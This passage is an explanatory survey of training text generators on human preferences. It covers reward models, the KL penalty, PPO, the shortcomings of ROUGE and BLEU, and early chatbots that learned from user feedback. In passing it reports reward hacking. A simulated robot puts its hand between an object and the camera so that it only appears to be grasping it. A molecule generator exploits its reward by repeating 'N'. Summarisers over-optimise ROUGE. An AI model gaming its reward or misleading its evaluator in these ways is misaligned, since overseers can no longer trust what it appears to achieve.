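# Training Text Generators on Human Preferences: Sentiment, Summaries and Safer Dialogue, 2015 to 2026

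## What does it mean to train a text generator on human preferences?

Training a text generator on human preferences means showing people several outputs for the same input, recording which one they choose, and adjusting the generator to produce more text of that kind. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became famous through chat assistants. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in late 2022, it named RLHF as the training method. In the years before, researchers had tried the idea on programs that continued a passage of fiction in a cheerful tone, summarised Reddit posts and news articles, or held a conversation.

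Chat assistants now go through several kinds of training after their initial training on web text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in September 2026, lists imitation of good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. RLHF belongs to the preference stage, which Lambert says mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down as a rule. Early experimenters relied almost entirely on RLHF, and they had to work out how to turn people's choices into a numerical score and how strongly to train a model to raise that score.

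### Predicting text and imitating it

A language model is a program, in practice a large neural network, that assigns probabilities to text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Based on the tokens so far, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model generates text by drawing a token from this distribution, appending it and repeating. Pretraining adjusts the network on a very large body of text until it predicts the next token well.

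*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) explains how a language model can be trained on a task. For a fixed input x, such as a news article of up to 1,000 words, the model gives a probability to each possible output y, such as a 100-word summary. This distribution over outputs is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the rule an agent uses to choose its actions.

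A model that has only been pretrained continues text whether or not the continuation is useful. Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. The standard first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which continues the next-token training on examples that people have written for the task. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the human wrote.

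This loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the human's own word, so it doesn't distinguish harmless alternatives from false ones. Suppose a Reddit post tells how the writer's brother crashed her car, and the human summary reads "My brother crashed my car." After "My brother", one model gives "crashed" a probability of 0.7 and "wrecked" the remaining 0.3. Another gives "crashed" 0.7 and "sold" 0.3. The first will sometimes use a harmless synonym, while the second will sometimes produce a false summary. Yet both have the same loss at this word, −log 0.7, or about 0.36 using the natural logarithm.

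In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) make this their first criticism of imitation and add two more. Imitation rewards a model for copying the bad human examples in a dataset as well as the good ones. Also, when a model trained only on human text is used, it must continue from its own earlier words, including any mistakes, a situation its training never covered.

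### From choices to a score

In preference training, researchers sample two or more of the model's outputs for each input and ask a person which is best. Each such judgement is called a comparison. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four outputs at a time, to spread the effort of reading each prompt over more outputs, while Stiennon and colleagues showed two. Both teams trained on comparisons rather than absolute scores, such as marks out of ten. In early trials, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and on synthetic tasks comparisons proved almost as useful as scores.

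Nobody can afford to ask a person about every output during training, and the policy may generate millions. So the comparisons go into a second network, the reward model, which learns to stand in for the labellers. Researchers usually build it from a copy of the language model, which already has some grip on language, and replace the last layer with one that puts out a single number, r(x, y), for an input and an output together. They then fit it with the pairwise loss:

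loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The underlying assumption is that the chance of a person preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between the two items' scores. This assumption goes back to a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and Elo ratings in chess use much the same idea.

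A score gap of 1 corresponds to a predicted preference of σ(1), or 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the human chose the higher-scoring output and 1.31 if they chose the other one. With a gap of 3, the prediction rises to 95% and the two losses become 0.05 and 3.05, so a wider gap lowers the loss slightly when the prediction is right and raises it much more when it is wrong. Over many comparisons, the loss is lowest when the predicted preferences match how often people choose each output. Where labellers split 73 to 27, the best gap is 1. This discards some information, because a pair that everyone finds nearly equal can end up with the same narrow gap as a pair that divides people into two firm camps.

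Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to every output's reward leaves those differences unchanged. Researchers therefore set the absolute level by convention. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's outputs, while Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries in the dataset averaged 0.

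### The penalty for drifting

The obvious way to use a reward model is to train the policy to score as high as it can. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy by this standard puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, even if the reward model is perfect. They grant that there is a case for this when a reader wants only the best summary, but they argue that a full distribution also carries information about how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most probable output is often a poor one.

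A separate danger is that real reward models are imperfect. Researchers train them on comparisons among a limited range of outputs, so there is less reason to trust their scores as the policy moves further from that range.

The remedy for both is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charge the policy for departing from it. Write π for the policy and ρ for the reference model. The reward that the policy receives in training is then

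R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where β sets the price. If the policy has made some output ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, that output's reward falls by 2.3β. Averaged over everything the policy generates, the deduction equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another; hence the name KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues gave it an extra job in their style experiments. They asked labellers to judge only the style of a continuation and left it to the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

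The idea of seeking reward while staying close to a "prior policy" came from control theory. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) applied it to sequence generators, using an already trained model as the prior policy. Jaques and colleagues applied it to dialogue in 2019.

For a given reward model and a given β, one can write down the best possible policy exactly:

π_opt(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

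Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can show that π_opt is the optimum by solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the penalised reward. The policy's average penalised reward is then β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_opt. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π_opt and positive otherwise, so the average is highest when π equals π_opt.

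Suppose an input has only three possible continuations. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, so the most likely continuation has the lowest score.

| | Reference model | Reward | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Continuation B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
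| Continuation C | 0.10 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Average reward | 0.60 | | 1.19 | 2.00 | 2.86 |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.95 |

For β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 20.1, which add up to 3.42, and dividing each weight by that sum gives the probabilities. At β = 2, the response that was originally most likely still comes out most often, despite its low score. At β = 0.5, the policy chooses C almost every time. Each further gain in reward requires more divergence. Moving from β = 2 to β = 1 adds about 0.8 of reward and 0.6 of divergence, while the next halving adds roughly the same reward for nearly twice the divergence. These gains are worthwhile only if C really deserves its score of 3.

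Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior belief about what text to produce, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the updated belief. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for the problem. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the formula to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

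### Getting near the optimum

The three-way example is easy because one can add up all the possibilities. Real text has too many for that. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Ziegler and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are roughly 10^113 possible continuations of the 24-token length they worked with. Researchers therefore cannot compute the constant Z(x) and have to approach the optimum by trial and error.

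Most of the early experiments trained the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO works in rounds. The current policy writes a batch of outputs, which then receive their penalised rewards. Another network, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward to expect from there on, and the difference between the outcome and this estimate is the token's advantage. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, going over the same batch several times. Because repeated passes can change the probabilities too much, PPO tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability at the start of the round. It clips the objective so that pushing this ratio beyond a set margin, such as 20%, brings no further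 gain. With that margin, if a token with a positive advantage started the round at 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 would not improve the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour earned 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version with no restraint averaged −0.39. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation to the explicit limit on each update in trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older and more computationally demanding algorithm.

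The clip, which is easily confused with the KL penalty, restrains how far the policy moves from its starting point in each round. Small changes can still add up over many rounds, and only the KL penalty penalizes the policy's total distance from the reference model.

Text generation also differs from most reinforcement learning problems in that the policy chooses an output token by token, but the reward model scores it only once, when it is complete. The value function has to distribute that score over the sequence. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own network, so that its early errors would not damage the pretrained policy, and initialized it with the reward model's weights. Their method therefore needs four large networks to train one text generator: the policy, the value function, the reward model and the frozen reference model. This partly explains why people kept looking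 for simpler methods.

Best-of-N sampling is a simpler option that leaves the policy unchanged. It draws N outputs from the model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In the example above, with N = 4, continuation C is chosen whenever it appears at least once, which happens about 34% of the time, compared with 10% for a single draw. This method requires no reinforcement learning, but every answer takes N times as much generation.

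### Where the recipe came from

Ziegler and colleagues took comparisons and the learned reward from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and the London laboratory DeepMind. That project trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games, rather than text generators. It tested whether they could master a task without access to the official score, guided only by people's choices between short video clips.

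Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They then watched pairs of clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and marked one as better, declared a tie, or passed. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. A reward model learned from these answers with the same kind of pairwise loss, with a clip's reward calculated as the sum of the rewards of its moments. Christiano and colleagues made one change, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make some mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. Meanwhile the agent trained on the predicted reward, and its newer behaviour supplied the next clips. To choose which pairs to show, the researchers fitted three copies of the reward model, each to a different resampling of the data, and picked the pairs on which the copies' predictions differed most. Choosing pairs this way did not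 clearly help, and in some tasks it made results worse.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The agents learned a substantial amount in most of the games, but in Qbert the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons beat the standard algorithm, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking while the official score rewarded only success. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labelling.

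In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand and got a less elegant flip.

These results are limited evidence. Each curve for real human feedback comes from a single run, and the researchers, who knew what their system needed, gave the feedback themselves for two of the robotics tasks and for the backflip. Two failures also look important in hindsight. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. OpenAI's post also describes a robot that was supposed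 to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the evaluator to be grasping it.

The method needed some changes to suit language. Christiano and colleagues trained their agents with TRPO and advantage actor-critic, while the text experiments mostly used PPO. Christiano's team also used no KL penalty against a reference model, because their agents began with random behaviour and there was nothing to preserve. A pretrained language model already writes fluent prose, which careless optimisation can ruin.

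### The main experiments by date

This outline draws on the literature reviews by Ziegler and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues and Lambert.

- 2015: Ranzato and colleagues train text generators by reinforcement learning on automatic scores for translation and summarisation.
- 2016: *Sequence Tutor* pairs a reward with a KL penalty against an already trained sequence model.
- 2017: Christiano and colleagues train game players and simulated robots on human comparisons.
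- 2018: Kreutzer and colleagues use human evaluations as the reward for machine translation.
- 2019: Jaques and colleagues train dialogue models on preferences implicit in how people respond.
- 2019: Hancock and colleagues have people tell a chatbot what it should have said, and continue supervised training on the answers.
- 2019: Böhm and colleagues learn a reward for news summaries from human ratings of 2,500 of them.
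- 2019: Ziegler and colleagues apply the full recipe to GPT-2, with 5,000 comparisons for style and 60,000 for summaries.
- 2020: Stiennon and colleagues collect 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries and train models of up to 6.7 billion parameters.
- 2020: Xu and colleagues work on safer chatbots, including a filter that discards an unacceptable reply and samples another.
- 2022: OpenAI trains InstructGPT to follow written instructions, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT.
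- 2022: Bai and colleagues at Anthropic train assistants on preferences for both helpfulness and harmlessness.
- 2022: DeepMind applies RLHF to general dialogue with its chatbot Sparrow.

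## Why did automatic scores give way to learned rewards?

In the mid-2010s, before researchers trained reward models to stand in for human judges of text, they used automatic scores, which were cheaper. These scores measure how much a system's wording overlaps with a text that a person wrote for the same input. Researchers had long used them to grade translation and summarisation systems, and when they began to train neural text generators by reinforcement learning, they used the same scores as the reward.

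### Counting shared words

The usual score for translation is BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues published in 2002. For summaries it is ROUGE, a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004. Both count the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that the output shares with a human-written reference.

ROUGE in its basic form measures recall. ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's single words that also occur in the output, and ROUGE-2 is the same share for adjacent word pairs. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A long output can have high recall because it includes nearly everything, so researchers often report an F-score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the output's words or word pairs that occur in the reference.

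BLEU starts from precision. With p₁ to p₄ standing for the precision on runs of one to four words,

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty. Without it, a very short output would score well if it used only words likely to appear in the reference. BP is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it is e^(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the output and r is the number in the reference.

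Suppose the reference summary of a news story is "The council voted to close the library in March." Here are the scores of two possible outputs, one false and one true:

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted to open the library in March (false) | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Councillors agreed that the library will shut in March (true) | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0 |

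All three sentences have nine words, so recall and precision are equal. The false summary has one wrong word, so it matches eight of the reference's nine words and six of its eight word pairs. The true summary shares only "the", "library", "in" and "March" with the reference, and no run of three words, so its p₃ is zero and so is its BLEU score. Researchers who need BLEU for single sentences usually smooth the counts to avoid this. Training a model to raise any of these scores teaches it to favor the false sentence.

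### Training on the score

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) wanted to close the gap between training text generators to predict the next word and grading their whole output with BLEU or ROUGE. Ordinary gradient descent cannot raise these scores directly because they come from counting whole words, so a tiny change to the network's weights either leaves the score unchanged or makes it jump.

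The team, at Facebook AI Research, used REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992. Like the later PPO, it makes the model's chosen words more probable if the output's score is above an estimate of the expected score, and less probable if it is below. The score can be any number, so the same method later worked with learned rewards.

REINFORCE failed when it started from a random model, because random text drawn from a vocabulary of around 10,000 words almost never earns a useful score. Ranzato and colleagues therefore developed MIXER, which starts with a model already trained by imitation. MIXER kept the imitation loss for all but the last two or three words of each sequence and used REINFORCE on those, then moved the boundary back in steps until REINFORCE covered the whole sequence. It raised ROUGE-2 from 13.0 to 16.2 on a scale of 100 in writing headlines from the first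 sentence of a news article, and BLEU from 17.7 to 20.7 in translation between German and English.

Those gains were in the scores that MIXER trained on, and they did not carry over well to other scores. The headline-writing model trained on ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, while plain imitation scored 8.2. One of the sample headlines also has the problem from the library example. The article's first sentence reported a warning that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures. MIXER's headline began "greece does not take radical measures", which reuses the article's words but turns a condition into a fact.

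In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Salesforce researchers Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a summarization model with ROUGE-L as the reward and asked people to judge the results. Their main dataset, CNN/Daily Mail, pairs news articles with human-written summaries of about 50 words. For each article, the model wrote one summary by random sampling and another by always taking the most probable word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less probable otherwise. The researchers had also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but the summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

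They compared this with imitation alone and with a weighted sum of the two losses. For 100 articles, five crowdworkers each rated the summaries from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores had the lowest scores on both human ratings, and was far behind on readability. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button began sensibly but then broke into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." This summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 50, compared with 42 for the model trained by imitation and 44 for the combined model.

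Paulus and colleagues concluded that a summariser should not optimise ROUGE alone. Their combined model also used an imitation loss, which kept its language readable, much as the KL penalty did in later experiments, and people liked its summaries best. But the reward was still ROUGE, so a fluent false summary could still score higher than a fluent true one.

### Learning the score from ratings

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) accepts that ROUGE ranks summarisation systems much as people do, but argues that this is the wrong test for a reward. The errors in ROUGE largely cancel out when scores are averaged over many articles. Reinforcement learning, however, adjusts the model using individual scores, so the reward has to distinguish a good summary of an article from a mediocre summary of the same article.

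Böhm and colleagues used ratings that Chaganty and colleagues had gathered in 2018 for 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Each article had four summaries written by machines and one by a person. Five crowdworkers rated each summary's overall quality on a three-point scale. Böhm and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between each automatic score and the average human rating, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. ROUGE-1 reached 0.290, ROUGE-L 0.274 and ROUGE-2 0.259. The versions of BLEU ranged from 0.256 to 0.317.

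They also checked how often summaries with high scores were good, which meant having an average human rating of at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and ranking among the top two for their article. Only about 40% of the summaries with high ROUGE scores met this standard.

The replacement for automatic scores was a reward model that needs only the article and the summary, not a reference summary. BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, converts both texts into lists of numbers, which a small network turns into a single score. The team trained only the small network because 2,500 examples were too few to adjust a model as large as BERT.

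They tried fitting the scores with regression, which reduces the squared difference between the model's score and the human rating, and with the pairwise loss that later became standard in preference training. Five summaries per article make ten pairs, so the 500 articles yielded up to 5,000 pairs. The researchers inferred each preference from the ratings rather than asking people to choose between summaries. On articles held back from training, the pairwise version had a correlation of 0.505 with human ratings and regression had 0.487. The choice of encoder mattered far more. With a smaller encoder that the team trained on the ratings, the pairwise version's correlation was only 0.318, barely higher than BLEU's. A learned reward evidently needed a model that had already learned a good deal about language.

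Even with the best version, only 56% of the summaries it picked as good met the human standard.

Böhm and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether their learned reward was good enough on an existing system that selects sentences from an article and then rewrites them. They replaced the ROUGE reward for selecting sentences with the learned one and left the rewriting step unchanged.

| Reward for selecting sentences | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Human rating (1 to 3) | Rated higher |
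|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

Human raters judged the new summaries clearly better, even though they scored lower on ROUGE. The difference in ratings is statistically significant (p = 0.0057), but it is based on 20 articles and three raters. Some of it probably comes from repetition, since six summaries from the ROUGE-trained system contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the system trained with the learned reward. The output still contained false statements. One article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent Floyd Mayweather turned up late, and a summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. The learned reward did not influence the rewriting network, so training with it could not have removed such errors.

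A second test, with 30 articles and five raters, compared systems that only copy sentences. The system with the learned reward averaged 2.52 out of 3, ahead of 2.27 and 1.66 for two systems trained on ROUGE. The lowest-rated system had the highest ROUGE scores. Its summaries were longer, which tends to raise ROUGE at that length, and four of the 30 contained redundant sentences. This comparison is weaker evidence about the reward because the three systems also differed in design, and the researchers gave their own system a hand-set bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences, where news writers put the main facts.

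The experiment supports the modest claim that a rough model of human ratings was a better target than ROUGE for these summarisers on news articles. Stiennon and colleagues made the same comparison a year later with far more human data. A learned reward can also fail when a model is optimised too hard against it, as ROUGE did for Paulus and colleagues. Researchers came to call this over-optimisation.

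### Which human signal to learn from

The cheapest human judgements are those that a company's customers already give. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 star ratings that eBay shoppers gave to the Spanish translations of 69,412 English product titles. Training on these ratings brought no significant improvement. Half of the titles had five stars, and when three bilingual annotators re-rated 1,000 titles, their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). One bean-seed listing averaged one star from shoppers and 4.66 from the annotators. The researchers could not tell whether shoppers were grading the translation, the picture, the product or the whole purchase.

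Clicks proved more useful. When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and showed their titles in Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the researchers scored the translation by the share of its words that also appeared in the query. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock, and clicked on a title that used the word "cerradura" for lock. A translation with "candado" would score higher. The reward still relied on shared words, but they now came from someone looking for the product. Training on 164,065 such clicks improved both BLEU and measures specific to the search task.

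The eBay result left open whether ratings fail in general or only when nobody controls how people give them. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, ran a controlled comparison on German talks translated into English. Sixteen students rated 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others chose between the same translations in 400 pairs. Agreement was almost the same in both groups, at 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for choices, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Adjusting the ratings for each person's average and spread, which made harsh and generous markers comparable, raised their agreement to 0.28, but choices can't be adjusted this way. People who saw a pair twice were more consistent than people who rated a translation twice (0.51 against 0.40), but with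 so few participants the difference was not significant.

Ratings were also easier to learn from than choices between two translations. A translation system that started at 27.0 BLEU reached 28.1 with a reward model trained on ratings and 27.8 with one trained on choices. Ziegler and colleagues, however, found a year later that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. The comparison may have favoured ratings somewhat, since a person who reads two translations supplies two ratings but only one choice. Kreutzer and colleagues measured the final systems only with automatic scores, so nobody knows which one readers would have preferred.

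Choices have an advantage when a system must learn quickly from one person. *APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018) presents a summariser that extracts sentences from about ten news articles on one topic and adapts to the reader. It shows the reader pairs of summaries, selecting those whose quality it is least able to predict, and fits a ranking to the answers with the Bradley–Terry model. Ten answers alone are too few, so it combines this ranking with a fixed rule of thumb for summary quality. The system then trains against the ranking by reinforcement learning for 5,000 rounds without asking the reader further questions. On one dataset, APRIL reached a ROUGE-1 score of 0.410 after ten choices. An earlier method, which used each answer for a single update and then discarded it, scored 0.392 after a hundred.

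The readers in those trials were simulated and chose whichever summary had the better ROUGE scores. Seven real people compared the finished summaries on three topics and preferred APRIL's every time, but they had not made the choices used to produce those summaries. *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019) followed up with 12 real users, who took an average of 43 seconds to choose between two summaries, compared with 102 seconds to mark the important phrases in one. The paper also reports that APRIL beat the earlier method in experiments with real users.

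The same study found that people chose more reliably between two summaries when the gap in quality was larger. On a ten-point quality scale, the researchers' fitted curve implies 61% correct choices for a gap of one point and 91% for a gap of five. But they defined quality, and so the correct choice, by ROUGE. Because ROUGE ranks individual summaries poorly, readers may have been right about some of the close pairs on which their choices were counted as errors.

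## How did early chatbots learn from people's reactions?

People react to every message a chatbot sends, which gives researchers far more to learn from than eBay's clicks and star ratings. Some of this feedback is explicit, as when users vote on a reply, rate the conversation, or tell the bot what it should have said. Researchers infer the rest from implicit signals, such as whether the user's next message sounds happy, whether they laugh, and how long they keep talking. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but users give little of it because it takes effort. Implicit feedback comes with every message, but researchers have to decide what it means. For example, a long conversation may mean that the user is enjoying it, or that the bot keeps misunderstanding them.

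### Corrections in plain words

In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), Li, Miller and colleagues at Facebook AI Research trained a bot to answer questions about films, using a teacher's comments on its answers. For each question, the bot picked one answer from a fixed list. One training method, reward-based imitation, trained the bot to repeat only the answers that earned a reward. Another, forward prediction, needed no reward and trained the bot to predict the teacher's next comment from the question and the bot's answer. For example, when the bot gave "fantasy" as the writer of *Coraline*, the teacher objected that this was a genre and suggested Henry Selick or Neil Gaiman. A bot that can predict this comment has learned something about who wrote *Coraline*.

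For the test with real people, the team used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The bot first learned from 1,000 questions with known answers, and crowdworkers then commented on its answers to 10,000 more. A bot trained only on the first 1,000 answered 33.3% of about 8,000 new questions correctly. Adding rewards for all its correct answers to the 10,000 questions raised this to 37.5%, while adding the comments instead raised it to 43.1%. However, the rewards came from an answer key, which small talk doesn't have, and the crowdworkers also saw the correct answers before commenting.

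Li and colleagues also found that a bot can spoil its own training data. In a simulation with a scripted teacher and simple questions about where characters had gone, forward prediction reached 100% accuracy in the third round of training, dropped to 30% in the fourth, recovered to 100%, then dropped to 29%. Once the bot was nearly always right, the teacher hardly ever objected, so the network learned to predict the same response whatever the bot said. Training equally on each kind of teacher response prevented these drops, as did having the bot answer at random half the time.

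Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, used corrections to train a small-talk chatbot. After each user message, a classifier estimated whether the user was satisfied. If so, the message became a new example of what to say at that point in a conversation. If not, the bot wrote "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and stored the answer. The network then learned to predict these answers as an extra task. The bot could have used only 53% of them word for word; the others gave instructions, suggestions or several options.

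A user's next message was a much better sign of a mistake than the bot's own uncertainty. A reply like "What are you talking about?" leaves little doubt that the bot made a mistake, while a bot may be uncertain only because several replies would be suitable. With 1,000 training examples, the satisfaction classifier reached an F-score of 0.84, compared with 0.56 for the best method that used the bot's uncertainty.

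The researchers measured how often the bot could pick a person's actual next message from 20 candidates. A bot trained on 20,000 examples from conversations between people was right 30.3% of the time, and adding 60,000 user messages and 60,000 corrections raised this to 39.7%. When the bot was trained on all 131,000 examples of human conversation, the same additions raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Adding the bot's own replies as examples to imitate made it less accurate, even when the classifier had judged that users liked them. For the bot trained on 20,000 human examples, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%.

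This bot chose its replies from 127,712 stored ones rather than composing them. The test gave it credit for choosing what one particular person had said. Like ROUGE, it gave no credit for a different reply that was just as good. Hancock and colleagues therefore showed that the bot imitated human conversation better after learning from users, but not that users preferred it.

### Learned judges of conversation

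Another approach was to train a network to predict how people would judge replies, then use its predictions to improve a bot that generates replies. *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (Yi, Goel and colleagues, 2019) used conversations from the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for chatbot builders. Crowdworkers answered four yes-or-no questions about each reply in more than 15,000 conversations: whether it was comprehensible, on topic and interesting, and whether they would want to continue the conversation.

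The evaluators that learned to predict these answers were only roughly accurate. Their scores had correlations of between 0.2 and 0.4 with separate human ratings. They had particular trouble predicting whether a reply was interesting. Crowdworkers found only 16% of replies interesting, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 84% of the time, slightly more often than the evaluator, which was right 83% of the time.

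Yi and colleagues used the evaluators in two ways. In the first, reranking, the generator produced 15 replies and a small network chose one based on the evaluators' scores. This resembles best-of-N sampling, although the candidates came from a search for probable replies instead of random draws. The second added the evaluators' scores to the training loss, so that the generator learned to write replies that scored well. Choosing a single word blocks ordinary gradient descent, so the researchers fed the evaluators a blend of all possible words, weighted by the generator's probabilities. This let them train the generator without reinforcement learning.

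Four people then rated replies in 250 interactions from 1 to 5:

| System | Coherence | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 2.34 | 1.80 |
| Evaluators in the training loss | 2.36 | 1.87 |
| Reranking | 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Both | 2.55 | 2.31 |

Reranking brought most of the improvement, but it is hard to credit this to human judgement alone. The team had trained the reranking network to use information from the evaluators to prefer whichever candidate had the higher BLEU score, a measure of word overlap, against the reply in the original conversation. Even the best system conversed poorly. For example, when a user named "movies" as a topic, it replied "what actor".

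### From melodies to conversation

The KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its starting point, was applied to music before dialogue. Natasha Jaques and her colleagues first used it in *Sequence Tutor*, on a network that had learned to write melodies from 30,000 songs. Without further training, the network's melodies wandered and repeated notes. The researchers wrote a reward based on rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and repeating short motifs. They knew that the rules captured only part of what makes a melody pleasant, so they used a frozen copy of the network to preserve what it had learned from real songs.

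In the original network's melodies, 63.3% of notes were excessively repeated. Training with the reward and the penalty cut this to 0.03% or less, and listeners rated the new melodies significantly higher. Training on the rules alone made the model lose nearly everything it had learned from the songs. The frozen network gave the resulting notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what random choice among the 38 possible notes and actions would produce.

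In a second experiment, the model generated chemical formulas for drug-like molecules. The researchers noticed that it could exploit the reward by repeating the one-letter formula "N" or writing long chains of carbon atoms, so they penalised both. Training raised the share of valid molecules from 30.3% to 35.8%, but even with the penalties the model favoured simple molecules, and its score on a standard measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

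### Why untried replies look good

Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used the KL penalty to train chatbots on people's reactions. They put more than 40 dialogue models online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies. They then trained new bots offline on this fixed batch, with no new conversations during training. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on such methods, live training can be very tedious for people because the bot mostly talks nonsense at first. Training offline also let the team check a bot for inappropriate behaviour before strangers used it.

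The team had no reward model trained on comparisons. Instead, they wrote a reward with seven parts, each with a similar weight:

- positive sentiment in the user's reply
- a shift from negative to positive sentiment during the conversation
- the length of the conversation
- the number of words the user typed
- laughter, counted by occurrences of "ha"
- similarity in meaning between the user's message and the bot's reply
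- questions from the bot, with half a point for a question word and half for a question mark

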